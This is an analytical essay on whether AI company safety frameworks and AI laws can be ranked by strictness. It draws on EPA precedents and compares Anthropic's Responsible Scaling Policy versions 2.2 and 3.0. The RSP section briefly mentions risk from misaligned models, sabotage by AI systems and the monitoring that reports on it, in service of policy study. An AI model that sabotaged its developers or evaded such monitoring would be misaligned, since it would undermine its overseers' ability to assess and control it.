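# Can AI safety frameworks and AI laws be ranked by stringency?

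## What safety frameworks and AI laws contain, and who wants them ranked

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI company states how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. Governments have meanwhile passed laws on the same risks, and some of those laws depend on the companies' own documents. Officials, journalists and campaigners often call one framework or law stricter than another. Strictness, or stringency, is how much a rule or commitment requires of those it binds. It is far from clear that stringency is a single quantity, like height, that can be compared across all frameworks and laws,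 although everyday use of the word suggests that it is.

### What a framework contains

Frameworks start from a list of risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, surveyed the twelve policies in force in December 2025 and found that the most common entries were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. The lists otherwise differ. Google DeepMind's also covers harmful manipulation and misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. Cohere's includes insecure computer code and illegally discriminatory outputs, which few people would call catastrophic.

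For each risk, a company usually sets one or more capability thresholds, which are stated levels of model ability that trigger extra safeguards. Nine of the twelve policies had them. OpenAI's, for example, has a "High" threshold for biology and chemistry. A model reaches it when it can give novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what they could do using the tools of 2021. Under the policy, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At a further threshold, "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

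Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe a full rule of this kind. The "if" is a measurable indicator of risk, the "then" is a measurable indicator of how well the safeguards work, and the company explains why meeting the second keeps the remaining risk tolerable. Actual frameworks fall well short of that. Many thresholds depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" and include no condition that an outsider could measure. The wording also differs between companies. Anthropic's nearest equivalent to OpenAI's High threshold, in the version METR surveyed, concerned significant help to people with basic technical training in both making or obtaining such weapons and deploying them. A reader cannot tell from the two texts which threshold a given model would cross first.

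Most of the safeguards are either security measures or deployment measures. Security measures protect a model's weights, the numerical parameters of the trained model, from theft. Deployment measures, such as filtering inputs and outputs or monitoring use, make the model harder to misuse. All twelve policies covered deployment, and eleven covered security.

A framework may also contain a pause commitment, a promise to stop developing or deploying a model if the required safeguards are not in place. Meta, for instance, promised to stop development if a model reached the company's critical risk threshold and Meta could not mitigate the risk. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine policies and for halting development in eight. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies hedge major steps, including pausing, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", so these counts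 somewhat overstate how firm the commitments are. The counts are also out of date, since Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its RSP. Nine months later, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anyone who compares only the written policies will miss both pauses that no policy required and failures to pause as promised.

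The last common element is governance, which covers who makes the decisions, who checks them and what outsiders get to see. Anthropic, for example, has an officer who oversees compliance with its policy, an anonymous channel for staff to report violations, and a yearly outside review of whether it has kept its main procedural commitments. All twelve companies also describe how they will revise their policies. Because a company can rewrite a voluntary promise, any ranking needs a date.

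### How laws came to rely on frameworks

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined later. They promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. If they could not keep a model's risk below those thresholds, they would not develop or deploy it at all. The commitments were voluntary, and each company could choose its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", so firms that signed the same text could commit to very different things.

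The European Union then used frameworks to help implement its AI Act, which puts special duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives companies a voluntary way to show they meet those duties. Companies that sign its *Safety & Security Chapter* commit to adopting a "state-of-the-art" framework. The framework must describe tiers of risk, the safeguards for each tier, and the company's estimate of when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the whole Code, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Companies that don't sign must prove compliance by other means. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules applied to new models from August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them, which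 include recalling a model, apply from August 2026.

*California SB 53* (2025) requires large developers of frontier models to write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. The legislature noted that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but found that not all developers were reporting consistently and in enough detail to protect the public. A company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois have since enacted laws that also deal with safety frameworks, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records.

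SB 53 lists topics that a framework must address, including thresholds, but it doesn't set a level for any threshold. How much the law demands of a company therefore depends partly on what the company has chosen to write. The state's attorney general has much more to enforce when a company's promises are detailed than when they are vague. Stelling and colleagues add that what would count as a violation remains legally unclear. Nobody can therefore fully rank such laws without also looking at the frameworks that companies write under them.

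### Who compares strictness, and what for

Some comparisons of stringency have legal effect. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office may accept compliance with a federal rule instead if the federal reporting requirements are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. The statute does not define "stricter", so officials would have to decide whether a federal rule with a shorter deadline but a narrower definition of an incident qualifies. The EU's AI Office has a related problem, because signatories of the Code promise to keep their frameworks at least state-of-the-art, and that seems hard to check without comparing each company's framework with the others'.

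Stelling and colleagues suggest that investors can use assessments of frameworks to judge their exposure to AI-related risks. Investors could lose money if a strict pause commitment forces a company to hold back a product, or if weak safeguards lead to an accident that the company has to pay for. The sums at stake are now very large. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86*, the newsletter of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it went public on 19 November 2026. The day before, the Center had led a public statement about the risks the company was taking. The statement now has more than a thousand signatories.

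There is less evidence about employees. Stelling and colleagues cite research finding that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects whom they can hire. This implies that some engineers and researchers care how their employer's safety record compares with its rivals', though it does not show that they read frameworks.

Campaigners use rankings and also produce them. The best known is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts gives companies letter grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took its headline finding from the index's July edition, whose reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause. Campaigners can cite such findings to legislators as evidence that voluntary promises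 do not last.

Companies also compare themselves with one another, and some have written the comparison into their policies. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP, as Williams and Freund describe it, the company will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and the cost is comparable. Its earlier policy allowed it to lower its own safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without "equivalent" measures. Both clauses require Anthropic to judge whose safeguards are stronger, and a mistake could leave its own weaker than they should be. Stelling and colleagues worry that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards slip across the whole industry.

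People who publicly call a safety framework or AI law strict tend not to say what they are comparing it with. On 18 November 2026 the governor of California issued a press release titled *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Here "framework" means the state's body of law, not a company policy. The strengthening consisted of recommendations that were not yet law, including mandatory independent oversight and a power to order the emergency shutdown of a model. A year earlier, *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened SB 53, a central part of that body of law. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists changes to the bill that support this account, including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and the removal of contractors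 from the whistleblower protections.

The governor and Winshell can both be right, because "nation-leading" compares California with other states, while "weakened" compares the final statute with its earlier draft. Winshell's claim is much easier to check, since nearly all the changes on the Assembly's list go in the same direction. Confirming that California leads the nation would require comparing its law with New York's and Illinois's provision by provision, then deciding how to rank them if each was stricter on some provisions.

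### The vocabulary of ordering

Three invented policies show what that last decision involves. Suppose only two things matter, how demanding the audits are and how early the thresholds trigger safeguards. Each of these points of comparison is a dimension. Suppose also that a careful reader has scored each policy from 1 to 3 on both dimensions, with higher scores being stricter.

| Policy | Audits | Thresholds |
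|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 |

Policy A matches C on thresholds and is stricter on audits, so A is stricter than C however the two dimensions are weighted. B is stricter than C for the same kind of reason. One policy dominates another if it is at least as strict on every dimension and stricter on at least one. Dominance does not rank A against B, because each is stricter than the other on at least one dimension. It therefore gives a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. A league table is a complete ordering, in which every pair is ranked, even if some are tied.

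The usual way to turn a partial ordering into a complete one is to combine the dimensions into a single score, giving each dimension a weight, or share of the total. If audits and thresholds each get half the weight, A scores 2, B scores 1.5 and C scores 1. If audits get a quarter and thresholds three quarters, A falls to 1.5 and B rises to 1.75, which makes B the stricter policy. B ranks above A whenever audits get less than one third of the weight. C stays last as long as both dimensions get some weight.

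The numbers in the table raise a second difficulty. Suppose that level 1 for audits means a check by the company's own staff, level 2 a single outside audit, and level 3 an outside audit every year. These levels form an ordinal scale, which gives only their order, so someone who thinks that outside auditors add little could just as well number them 1, 1.2 and 1.4. With equal weights, A would then score 1.2 against B's 1.5, and the ranking would flip even though the policies, the order of the levels and the weights stay the same. An average requires a cardinal scale, on which the gaps between levels have a definite size.

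The same choice arises in real indices. Letter grades are ordinal, and the Future of Life Institute converts them into numbers on the scale that American schools use for grade averages, where an A is 4.0, an A- is 3.7 and a B+ is 3.3. Dropping from A- to B+ therefore lowers a company's score slightly more than dropping from A to A-. This difference comes from the convention, which may be a good one, and not from anything the reviewers found out about AI companies.

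If policy A has tighter audits and policy B has tighter thresholds, even someone who knows both documents thoroughly may be unable to say which is stricter. They may lack a set of weights and a scale that they could defend to somebody who disagreed, or the question may have no answer for this pair.

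## What "stricter" can mean

The table of invented policies relied on a careful reader knowing what makes an audit or a threshold stricter. But people use "stricter" in at least four ways, and a rule can be stricter than another in one sense and less strict in a different sense. Environmental and health lawyers faced this problem long before anyone regulated AI, and some of the clearest examples come from their work.

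### Four meanings

In the permission sense, A is stricter than B if B permits everything that A permits, and also permits something that A forbids. A rule permits an action if a firm could take it while fully complying, whether or not anyone would punish a breach. The definition covers duties as well as bans, since a duty to report forbids staying silent. Thomas (1984), in *Determining Whether State Hazardous Waste Management Requirements are Broader in Scope*, a memo for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), gives the example of a state that requires a report every year when the federal rule requires one every two years. Reporting every year satisfies both rules, but reporting every two years satisfies only the federal one.

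Permission ranks some sets of rules clearly, but it can't rank many others. US law lets California set its own car emission standards if EPA grants a waiver. Until 1977, as the D.C. Circuit's *Ford Motor Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1979) recounts, the state's standards had to be at least as strict as the federal ones in every respect, so any car that met California's rules also met the federal rules. California then wanted tighter limits on nitrogen oxides and would accept looser limits on carbon monoxide. Under such standards, a car could pass in California and fail federally, or the reverse, so neither set of rules was stricter in the permission sense. When rules consist of separate limits like these, permission and dominance give the same results.

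Congress dealt with this in 1977 by requiring only that California's standards be "in the aggregate, at least as protective of public health and welfare" as the federal ones. This test uses the protection sense of "stricter", in which A is stricter than B if A leaves less risk. Ford wanted to keep selling cars built to California's standards in other states, and argued that those standards were more stringent in meaningful respects. The court rejected the argument because a car that failed a federal limit did not comply with federal law, however well the California standards as a whole protected health.

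A rule can permit more than another and still be more protective. *Determining Equivalency of State RCRA Hazardous Waste Programs* (Hale, 2005), another EPA memo, describes a Vermont rule on used oil filters. Federal regulations exempted filters from the hazardous-waste rules if their owners drained them hot. Vermont also exempted filters that owners drained cold and then crushed. EPA accepted Vermont's rule as equivalent because the state's data showed that crushing removed at least as much oil as hot draining. Hale thought Vermont's rule was more protective than a copy of the federal rule would have been, because junkyards typically cannot drain filters hot and would otherwise throw them away.

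In the burden sense, A is stricter than B if A places a greater burden on those it binds. The burden may be expense, delay or a product that never reaches the market, and which is stricter may depend on whether one counts the total burden or the burden per firm. It also depends on what firms would have done anyway. A duty to publish a safety framework adds little burden for a company that already publishes one and more for one that has to start from nothing. Greater protection does not always mean greater burden. Ford told EPA that California cars would be cheaper and use less gasoline than cars built to the federal standards, even as it argued that California's standards were more stringent.

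In the legal-force sense, A is stricter than B if A is harder to escape. A company can escape a voluntary promise by ignoring it or rewriting it, and a statute makes both more difficult. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, grade legal force on five levels:

1. a strategy or white paper that creates no obligations
2. voluntary guidance
3. softer tools, such as conditions that apply only to government suppliers
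4. a binding regulation or executive order, with legal consequences for a breach
5. a broad statute with strong enforcement powers and penalties

Even this one meaning has several parts. Japan's AI Promotion Act is a statute, but it sets no fines or criminal penalties for companies. The government can request information, issue guidance and disclose who has failed to comply. The Act has the legal rank described in level 5 but not the penalties. Scorers must choose the highest level whose whole description fits, so they would have to place the Act lower, possibly below a mere regulation that carries fines.

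### Scope, specificity, enforcement and effect

Scope is who and what a rule covers. US hazardous-waste law distinguishes it from stringency. Once EPA has authorised a state's programme, it can enforce the state's "more stringent" rules but not those that are only "broader in scope". *Determining Whether State Hazardous Waste Requirements are More Stringent or Broader* (Johnson and Shinkman, 2014) gives EPA's regional offices a two-step test. A state rule that covers more firms or wastes than the federal rules is generally broader in scope. Any other state rule is more stringent if it has a federal counterpart and broader in scope if it has none. For example, a state rule that makes firms log the weekly inspections already required by federal rules is more stringent. A state rule that lowers the concentration of lead at which waste counts as hazardous is broader in scope, at least for the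 extra waste it covers.

South Korea's AI Basic Act defines high-performance AI partly by a threshold of 10^26 computing operations. If another country copied the Act but set the threshold at 10^25, the copy would be broader in scope by EPA's test. It would also be stricter in the permission sense, because it would forbid developers of models between the two thresholds from doing some things the Korean law allows. Both descriptions are right, provided one says which developers the comparison covers. Developers whose models exceed both thresholds face the same demands under either law, but the copy permits less across all developers.

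EPA itself has had trouble distinguishing greater stringency from broader scope. Guidance from 1982 treated a smaller exemption for firms that produce little waste as an example of greater stringency. Thomas reclassified it as broader scope in 1984. Thirty years later, Johnson and Shinkman called that classification incorrect because the federal rules already regulated small producers, though less extensively than large ones.

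Specificity is how exactly a rule states what it requires. A company's promise to publish one page about its models every March would be very specific but very undemanding. A scoring scheme can easily reward specificity by accident. Prabhakar and colleagues use a general scale that runs from "absent" through "vague" and "partial" to "comprehensive/specified". On such a scale, a light duty with every detail filled in can score higher than a heavy one whose details officials have yet to settle.

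The text of a rule, its enforcement and its effect are also separate. The text includes the rule's formal powers and penalties, enforcement is what the authorities do when somebody breaks the rule, and the effect is what changes in the world. Prabhakar and colleagues score only the text, and they warn that a carefully drafted law can score well even if officials enforce it weakly. Two lawyers could settle most disputes about permission by reading the documents. Legal force also starts from the text, but a company can in practice escape a rule if the agency responsible has no staff to apply it. Burden and protection depend on how firms and regulators behave, so ranking two new laws by protection requires a forecast, and measuring stringency by cost or results requires data that no statute contains.

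Effectiveness, or how well a rule achieves its purpose, is also a separate concept. A modest rule can fully achieve its purpose and still leave more risk than an ambitious rule that only partly achieves its own.

### Hard cases

Suppose a statute requires AI developers to take "reasonable care", while another government publishes voluntary guidance on how to test a model, who signs off the results and when to stop. The statute has more legal force, but the guidance may well be stricter in the permission sense, because a court could accept conduct that falls well short of the guidance as reasonable care. Prabhakar and colleagues give the EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act 5 each for legal force, and give Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, which is detailed but voluntary, 2. These scores don't measure content, and Singapore's guidance can describe a practice more clearly than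 a broadly worded statute does. If a scorer merged legal force and content into one number, nobody could tell whether a middling score meant a binding law that requires little or demanding guidance that is voluntary.

Their own scheme does not fully separate legal force from safety. A policy that encourages independent audits without requiring them gets 2 out of 5 on the audit scale, however rigorous the audits it describes. Voluntary guidance therefore loses points twice for being voluntary, once under legal force and again under safety.

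Adding an escape clause to a rule, such as the one in Anthropic's earlier policy that let a company lower its safeguards when a competitor's were weaker, makes the rule less strict in the permission sense because the company may do more. It is harder to compare a demanding rule that has an exception with a mild rule that has none. Suppose rule A requires an outside audit before release unless a competitor has already released a similar model, and rule B always requires an internal test. Once a competitor has released a similar model, A permits a release with no testing, which B forbids. Before then, A forbids a release with only an internal test, which B permits. The two rules therefore can't be ranked by what they permit. Which one protects better depends on how often competitors release first, which could be most of the time in a close race.

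It seems cleaner to treat escape clauses and other exceptions as part of what a rule permits, rather than as a weakness in its legal force, because a company that uses one is still complying with the rule. Legal force then means only how hard it is to break or rewrite the rule.

A company might also set a threshold so high that nothing reaches it, for example by promising to halt development of any model that could disable a national power grid unaided. If no model comes close, the promise neither restricts the company nor reduces risk today. It is stricter than no promise if one considers everything a company could conceivably do, but not if one considers only what the company can do this year. A comparison of what rules permit therefore needs to state a range of conduct and a date. As models improve, the same promise may begin to forbid something the company could otherwise do. A threshold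 set in computing operations can instead weaken over time, covering fewer dangerous models if developers learn to build equally capable ones with less computing.

A strict rule can impose a heavy burden on each firm it binds but cost little in total because it binds very few. ITIF's *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation in the United States* (2011), a literature review by an American think tank, lists scope and stringency as separate features of a regulation, and notes that firms may redesign their products to avoid a narrow rule. An AI developer could do the same by training a model just under a computing threshold. How much the rule protects people depends on where the risk comes from. If three companies build every model capable of helping with a biological weapon, a law that binds only those three covers almost all of that risk. The same law may do very little about fraud, because much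 weaker models are good enough for that.

The last case is a costly rule that reduces no risk. CERRE's *Designing Innovation Friendly Regulation* (2026), a report from a European think tank, warns that excessively weak regulation may impose compliance costs without changing behaviour. CERRE contrasts this with excessively stringent regulation, so it evidently does not think that costs alone make a rule stringent. A duty to file a 400-page report that nobody reads is stricter than no duty in the burden sense, and also in the permission sense because it forbids not filing, but it is no stricter in the protection sense. Most people would probably call such a duty onerous before they called it strict. Burden is therefore more plausible as a sign of strictness than as its definition, and it is an unreliable sign because a badly designed form also costs money to complete.

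### Is anything strict overall?

D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023), in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, call an adjective multidimensional if whether it applies depends on several underlying dimensions. Their main example is "healthy". If a person has strong muscles and joints but a weak heart, whether she is healthy overall, or healthier than somebody else, depends somehow on both. Sassoon (2013), in *A Typology of Multidimensional Adjectives*, observes that "healthy" invites the question "in what respect?". She treats "long" differently. A film can be long in time and a road long in distance, but nobody uses the word for both at once, so it has no overall sense that combines them.

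Within a single meaning, "strict" works like "healthy", which combines several dimensions. People say that a framework is strict except on audits, or strict overall, and they expect the listener to weigh audits against thresholds somehow. Between burden and protection, "strict" works more like "long", which has separate meanings for distance and time. A lobbyist who calls a law strict because compliance is expensive and a campaigner who calls it strict because it prevents accidents are talking about different things, and an average of the two would be of little use to either. It is less clear whether permission and legal force are separate in this way, since many people would want both a demanding text and a penalty behind it before they called a rule strict overall. Specialists disagree about even simpler words, such as "large" when said of a city. D'Ambrosio and Hedden report that the linguist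 Christopher Kennedy takes it to refer either to the city's population or to its sprawl, and they reply that it can also depend on both together.

This supports the argument that "which is stricter?" is an ill-formed question until somebody chooses a meaning. The four meanings give different rankings for some real pairs, such as Vermont's filter rule and its federal counterpart, and ordinary usage does not determine which meaning is correct. If the argument is right, an unqualified claim that one law is stricter than another is neither true nor false, like the claim that a film is longer than a road.

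Legal practice offers some evidence for this. Hale points out that the hazardous-waste statute forbids states to impose "less stringent" requirements without defining the term, which can be read in more than one way. EPA chose to compare environmental results instead of wording. The eCFR's *Preemption of State Law*, part of the US government's online code of regulations, defines "more stringent" for health privacy. A state law is more stringent than the federal rule if it meets at least one of six criteria, which include forbidding a disclosure that the federal rule permits, requiring firms to keep records for longer, and giving patients greater privacy protection. The list mixes permission, burden and protection. If officials applied it to whole laws, two laws could each count as more stringent than the other, which makes no sense for an ordinary comparative like "taller". The definition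 is workable because officials compare one provision at a time.

One can defend the question as well-formed by comparing "stricter" with "healthier", a word people use without an agreed formula for it. D’Ambrosio and Hedden think that there is usually more than one acceptable way to combine the dimensions of such a word. On their view, a comparison is determinately true if it is true on all of these ways, determinately false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise indeterminate. They imagine Bill, who has great muscles and joints and a mediocre heart, and a long series of possible versions of Suzy. Every Suzy has somewhat worse muscles and joints than Bill, and each has a slightly better heart than the one before. The first Suzy, whose heart is worse than Bill's, is clearly not as healthy as he is, and the last, whose heart is much better, clearly is. Nobody can point to the place where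 the answer changes, so the comparison is vague, but vague words are still usable. For most such adjectives, D’Ambrosio and Hedden find it implausible that the word is incoherent and only comparisons in a single respect make sense, because people seem to use these words successfully without restricting attention to one dimension.

Some claims about strictness, like those about the first and last Suzy, can be made without first choosing a definition. The cut in SB 53's maximum penalty weakened the bill's legal force and did not make it stricter in any of the four senses, so Winshell could call it a weakening under any of them.

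The permission sense avoids most of this vagueness. D'Ambrosio and Hedden discuss a similar comparison from logic, in which one theory is stronger than another if it implies everything the other implies and more. Logical strength has infinitely many dimensions, one for each sentence a theory might imply, yet the comparison is precise. They doubt, for grammatical reasons, that "logically stronger" is a true comparative form of "logically strong", but the permission comparison has the same structure, with "forbids" in place of "implies". It is also precise, but it leaves a great many pairs unranked.

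The reply shows that "stricter" is not meaningless, but it doesn't justify combining everything that people call strictness. People with different views of health share a rough idea of a body that works well, which limits how they can reasonably weigh a heart against a knee. There is no similar shared idea for weighing cost to firms against reduction of risk. Even EPA, which compares hazardous-waste rules by their results, limits what it will combine. According to Hale, a state cannot make up for weak inspection rules with strict training rules, because the two presumably have different effects. It seems reasonable to use "stricter" without specifying a meaning when all four meanings rank a pair the same way, and to specify one when they don't.

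Under SB 53's incident-reporting clause, California officials may have to assess a federal rule that has a shorter deadline than the state's but a narrower definition of an incident. In the permission sense, the federal rule is not stricter, because a company could comply with it and never report some incidents that California requires it to report. In the protection sense, it might be stricter, if faster reports of the worst incidents prevent more harm than the missing reports would have. If the legislature had written "permits no more than" or "leaves no more risk than" instead of "stricter than", officials would at least know which sense to apply.

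## A policy revision that tightened and loosened at once

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025, and replaced it with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) on 24 February 2026. Readers have disagreed since then about whether the new version is weaker. The two versions are a good test of what "stricter" means because the same company wrote both to deal with largely the same risks.

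Version 2.2 grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with ASL-2 as the default. ASL-3 required Anthropic to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and to protect model weights from most attackers, including criminal and terrorist groups, though not from states that specifically targeted the company. When a model reached a capability threshold, or when Anthropic could not show that it was safely below one, the company had to apply the safeguards listed for that threshold. If it could not apply ASL-3 immediately, its chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance. If those also failed, Anthropic promised to withdraw the model from use or delete its weights, and to pause training of any model at least as capable until ASL-3 security was in place.

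For each threshold, a table in Version 3.0 lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do in one column, and what it thinks the whole industry should do in another. The older text combined the two.

### The changes by dimension

| Dimension | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or deployment of potentially catastrophic models unless safeguards keep risk acceptable | Promises to delay only in two situations, both of which depend on competitors | Looser |
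| Security against states | Required at the higher AI-research threshold and expected at the higher weapons threshold | Recommended for the industry as a whole | Looser |
| Safeguards for future models | Set two levels ahead, the further one barely defined | Set one level ahead | Looser |
| AI-research thresholds | Two, the lower of which required a case that risks from misaligned models were acceptable | One, close to the old higher threshold | Looser |
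| Weapons covered | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Chemical, biological | Looser |
| Sabotage by AI systems | No separate category | Separate category, with public reporting on capabilities, monitoring and risk | Tighter |
| Public reporting | Summaries of test results and safeguards when a model is deployed | Risk Reports every three to six months, with an overall assessment of risk | Tighter |
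| Internal models | No public report required | Covered if they pose significant risks beyond those of public models | Tighter |
| Safety goals | No published list required | Public Roadmap of non-binding goals | Tighter |
| Competitors' better safeguards | No duty to match them | Significant effort to match them at comparable cost | Tighter |
| Outside review of risk findings | Input from experts | Full published review in some cases | Tighter |
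| Existing safeguards | ASL-3 | ASL-3 or better | Unchanged |

Each version is stricter than the other on some rows. The number of rows on which each is stricter means little, because it depends on how the table is divided. One could split public reporting into several rows or merge it with internal models.

The permission sense doesn't rank the two versions either. Under version 2.2, Anthropic could have used a dangerous model internally for a year without publishing anything about it, which version 3.0 forbids. Under version 3.0, Anthropic may train a model that passes the AI-research threshold without security against state attackers, which version 2.2 forbade unless the company used an escape clause. Legal force hardly changed, since both versions are voluntary and the board can amend either after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that oversees parts of Anthropic's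 governance. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic now meets its statutory duties through a separate compliance document.

Some of the loosening is smaller than it looks. Anthropic never defined the ASL-4 safeguards beyond the general aim of stopping state attackers. The detailed procedure for pausing covered only ASL-3, which Anthropic already had in place when it rewrote the policy. For anything above ASL-3, the duty to pause came from the general promise at the start of the policy and from a promise that Anthropic would write its own safeguard requirements before training or deploying a model that needed them.

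The removal of the lower AI-research threshold mattered sooner. A model crossed that threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed it, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. The company published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. If a model had crossed the threshold, version 2.2 would have required an "affirmative case" explaining how Anthropic had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. A Risk Report under version 3.0 may contain much of the same evidence, but in it Anthropic can conclude that the risk is high and that the benefits justify going ahead.

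Some of the tightening is also modest. The company says the Roadmap's public goals are not hard commitments. It must obtain an outside review only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model (one past the AI-research threshold) and the report's public version omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Anthropic promises to match a competitor's better safeguards, but it does not have to delay anything while it catches up.

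The Risk Reports are more substantial. They must state the risk that remains after safeguards for each kind of threat, explain why the benefits justify it, and report cases where Anthropic's practice departed from the previous report. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has more than sixty pages on misaligned models in high-stakes settings alone. A company can still hide a problem, because it writes the report and chooses the redactions, but it must disclose much more than version 2.2 required.

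The revision also made small changes that few commentators mention. Version 3.0 omits version 2.2's promise to notify the US government when a model needed more than ASL-2 protection. Anthropic also used to promise that it would periodically publish information about staff reports of possible breaches. It now promises regular updates to the board and says that it "may" tell the public about serious confirmed breaches. But it tightened the reporting process in one respect, by letting staff who report a breach choose between at least two recipients.

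### The reversed default

The escape clause in version 2.2 was a footnote. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor with weaker ones posed a serious risk to the world, on the grounds that Anthropic's own models would then add little to the danger. To use it, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and make a significant effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

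Williams and Freund describe the rewrite as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start with a high level of safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did less. It now starts with a lower level and raises it if competitors do more or if Anthropic has a clear lead. Which version is stricter therefore depends on what other companies are doing and on how capable the model is.

Suppose first that Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Version 2.2 would have required security against state attackers and probably an affirmative case as well. These requirements are fairly similar, except that the commitment in version 3.0 lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

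If competitors also have such models and can all show that they have contained the risk, Anthropic must at least match their overall risk reduction, or delay if it can't. This could be more demanding than version 2.2 if the competitors' safeguards go beyond what Anthropic would have written into ASL-4.

If the competitors are all careless, version 2.2 could have allowed weaker protections than version 3.0 does, because its footnote set no limit on how far Anthropic could lower its safeguards. Without that footnote, version 2.2 looks far more demanding in this case. Version 3.0 promises to keep at least ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse, with no exception for careless competitors. It also requires the board and the Trust to approve any Risk Report in which a comparison with competitors plays a major role in the decision to go ahead.

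The field could easily have some careful companies, some careless ones and no clear leader. In that case, neither promise to delay applies, because one requires a clear lead and the other requires every relevant competitor to be careful. The old footnote could have applied, since a single careless developer was enough to trigger it. But to use it, Anthropic would have had to decide openly to depart from its own standard, whereas under version 3.0 going ahead is the default.

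Version 2.2 most clearly requires more for a model that could help an expert team develop a new biological weapon but is not highly capable at AI research. Under that version, Anthropic could not have trained or deployed such a model without first specifying the safeguards the model needed, which the company expected to be ASL-4. Version 3.0 contains no promise to delay such a model, whatever competitors do. But version 3.0 requires more for a model that has reached no threshold, because the duty to publish Risk Reports applies to every publicly deployed model.

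### The verdicts

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, considers the move away from implied promises to pause the biggest change in version 3.0. He defends it without claiming that the new policy is as binding as the old one. In his view, a safety policy should reduce risk as much as it can for a given cost to the business, and the value of a rigid promise depends on the forecast behind it. He thinks protecting model weights against state attackers in the time likely to be available would have required a pause, perhaps for years, while less careful developers continued. He also says the prospect of a pause put pressure on risk assessments, because declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have been very costly for the company.

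Critics on internet forums reply that the conditional promise to pause was the main point of the policy. Some say that Anthropic employees had told them it was binding, and that people made career decisions partly because of it. They also object that a company has hardly committed itself to anything if it can rewrite a promise before keeping it becomes hard. Version 3.0 gives this objection some support, because Anthropic states in it that the situation it fears, pausing while others with weak safeguards move ahead, "has not yet arisen".

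Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively, mainly because dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying the policy. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they regarded the old commitments as conditional because of the footnote, so they thought it better for the company to admit its constraints than to retain a promise it would not honor. They also valued the Risk Reports and the Roadmap. They still worry that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding transparency. The Future of Life Institute has called on Anthropic to reverse the change.

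These people would probably agree on most of the directions in the table above. They disagree about how strong the old promise was, which depends partly on how one reads it. The footnote is attached to a sentence about how Anthropic amends its policy. Williams and Freund read it as an exception that made every commitment conditional, but it can also be read as a warning that the company might one day change its rules. On the second reading, the promise was firmer while it lasted but just as easy to remove.

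They also make different forecasts, and reading the two texts can't settle which is right. If Anthropic would never have paused, the old promise reduced risk only by encouraging preparation and embarrassing the company when it fell short. If there was a fair chance of a pause, and a pause would have pushed governments to act, the loss is much greater.

Weights also matter, most visibly where Williams and Freund differ from the Future of Life Institute. Williams and Freund think better reporting helps compensate for the lost promise. The institute's call for a reversal suggests that it doesn't think the new measures compensate enough, though it might simply want both the promise and the new measures.

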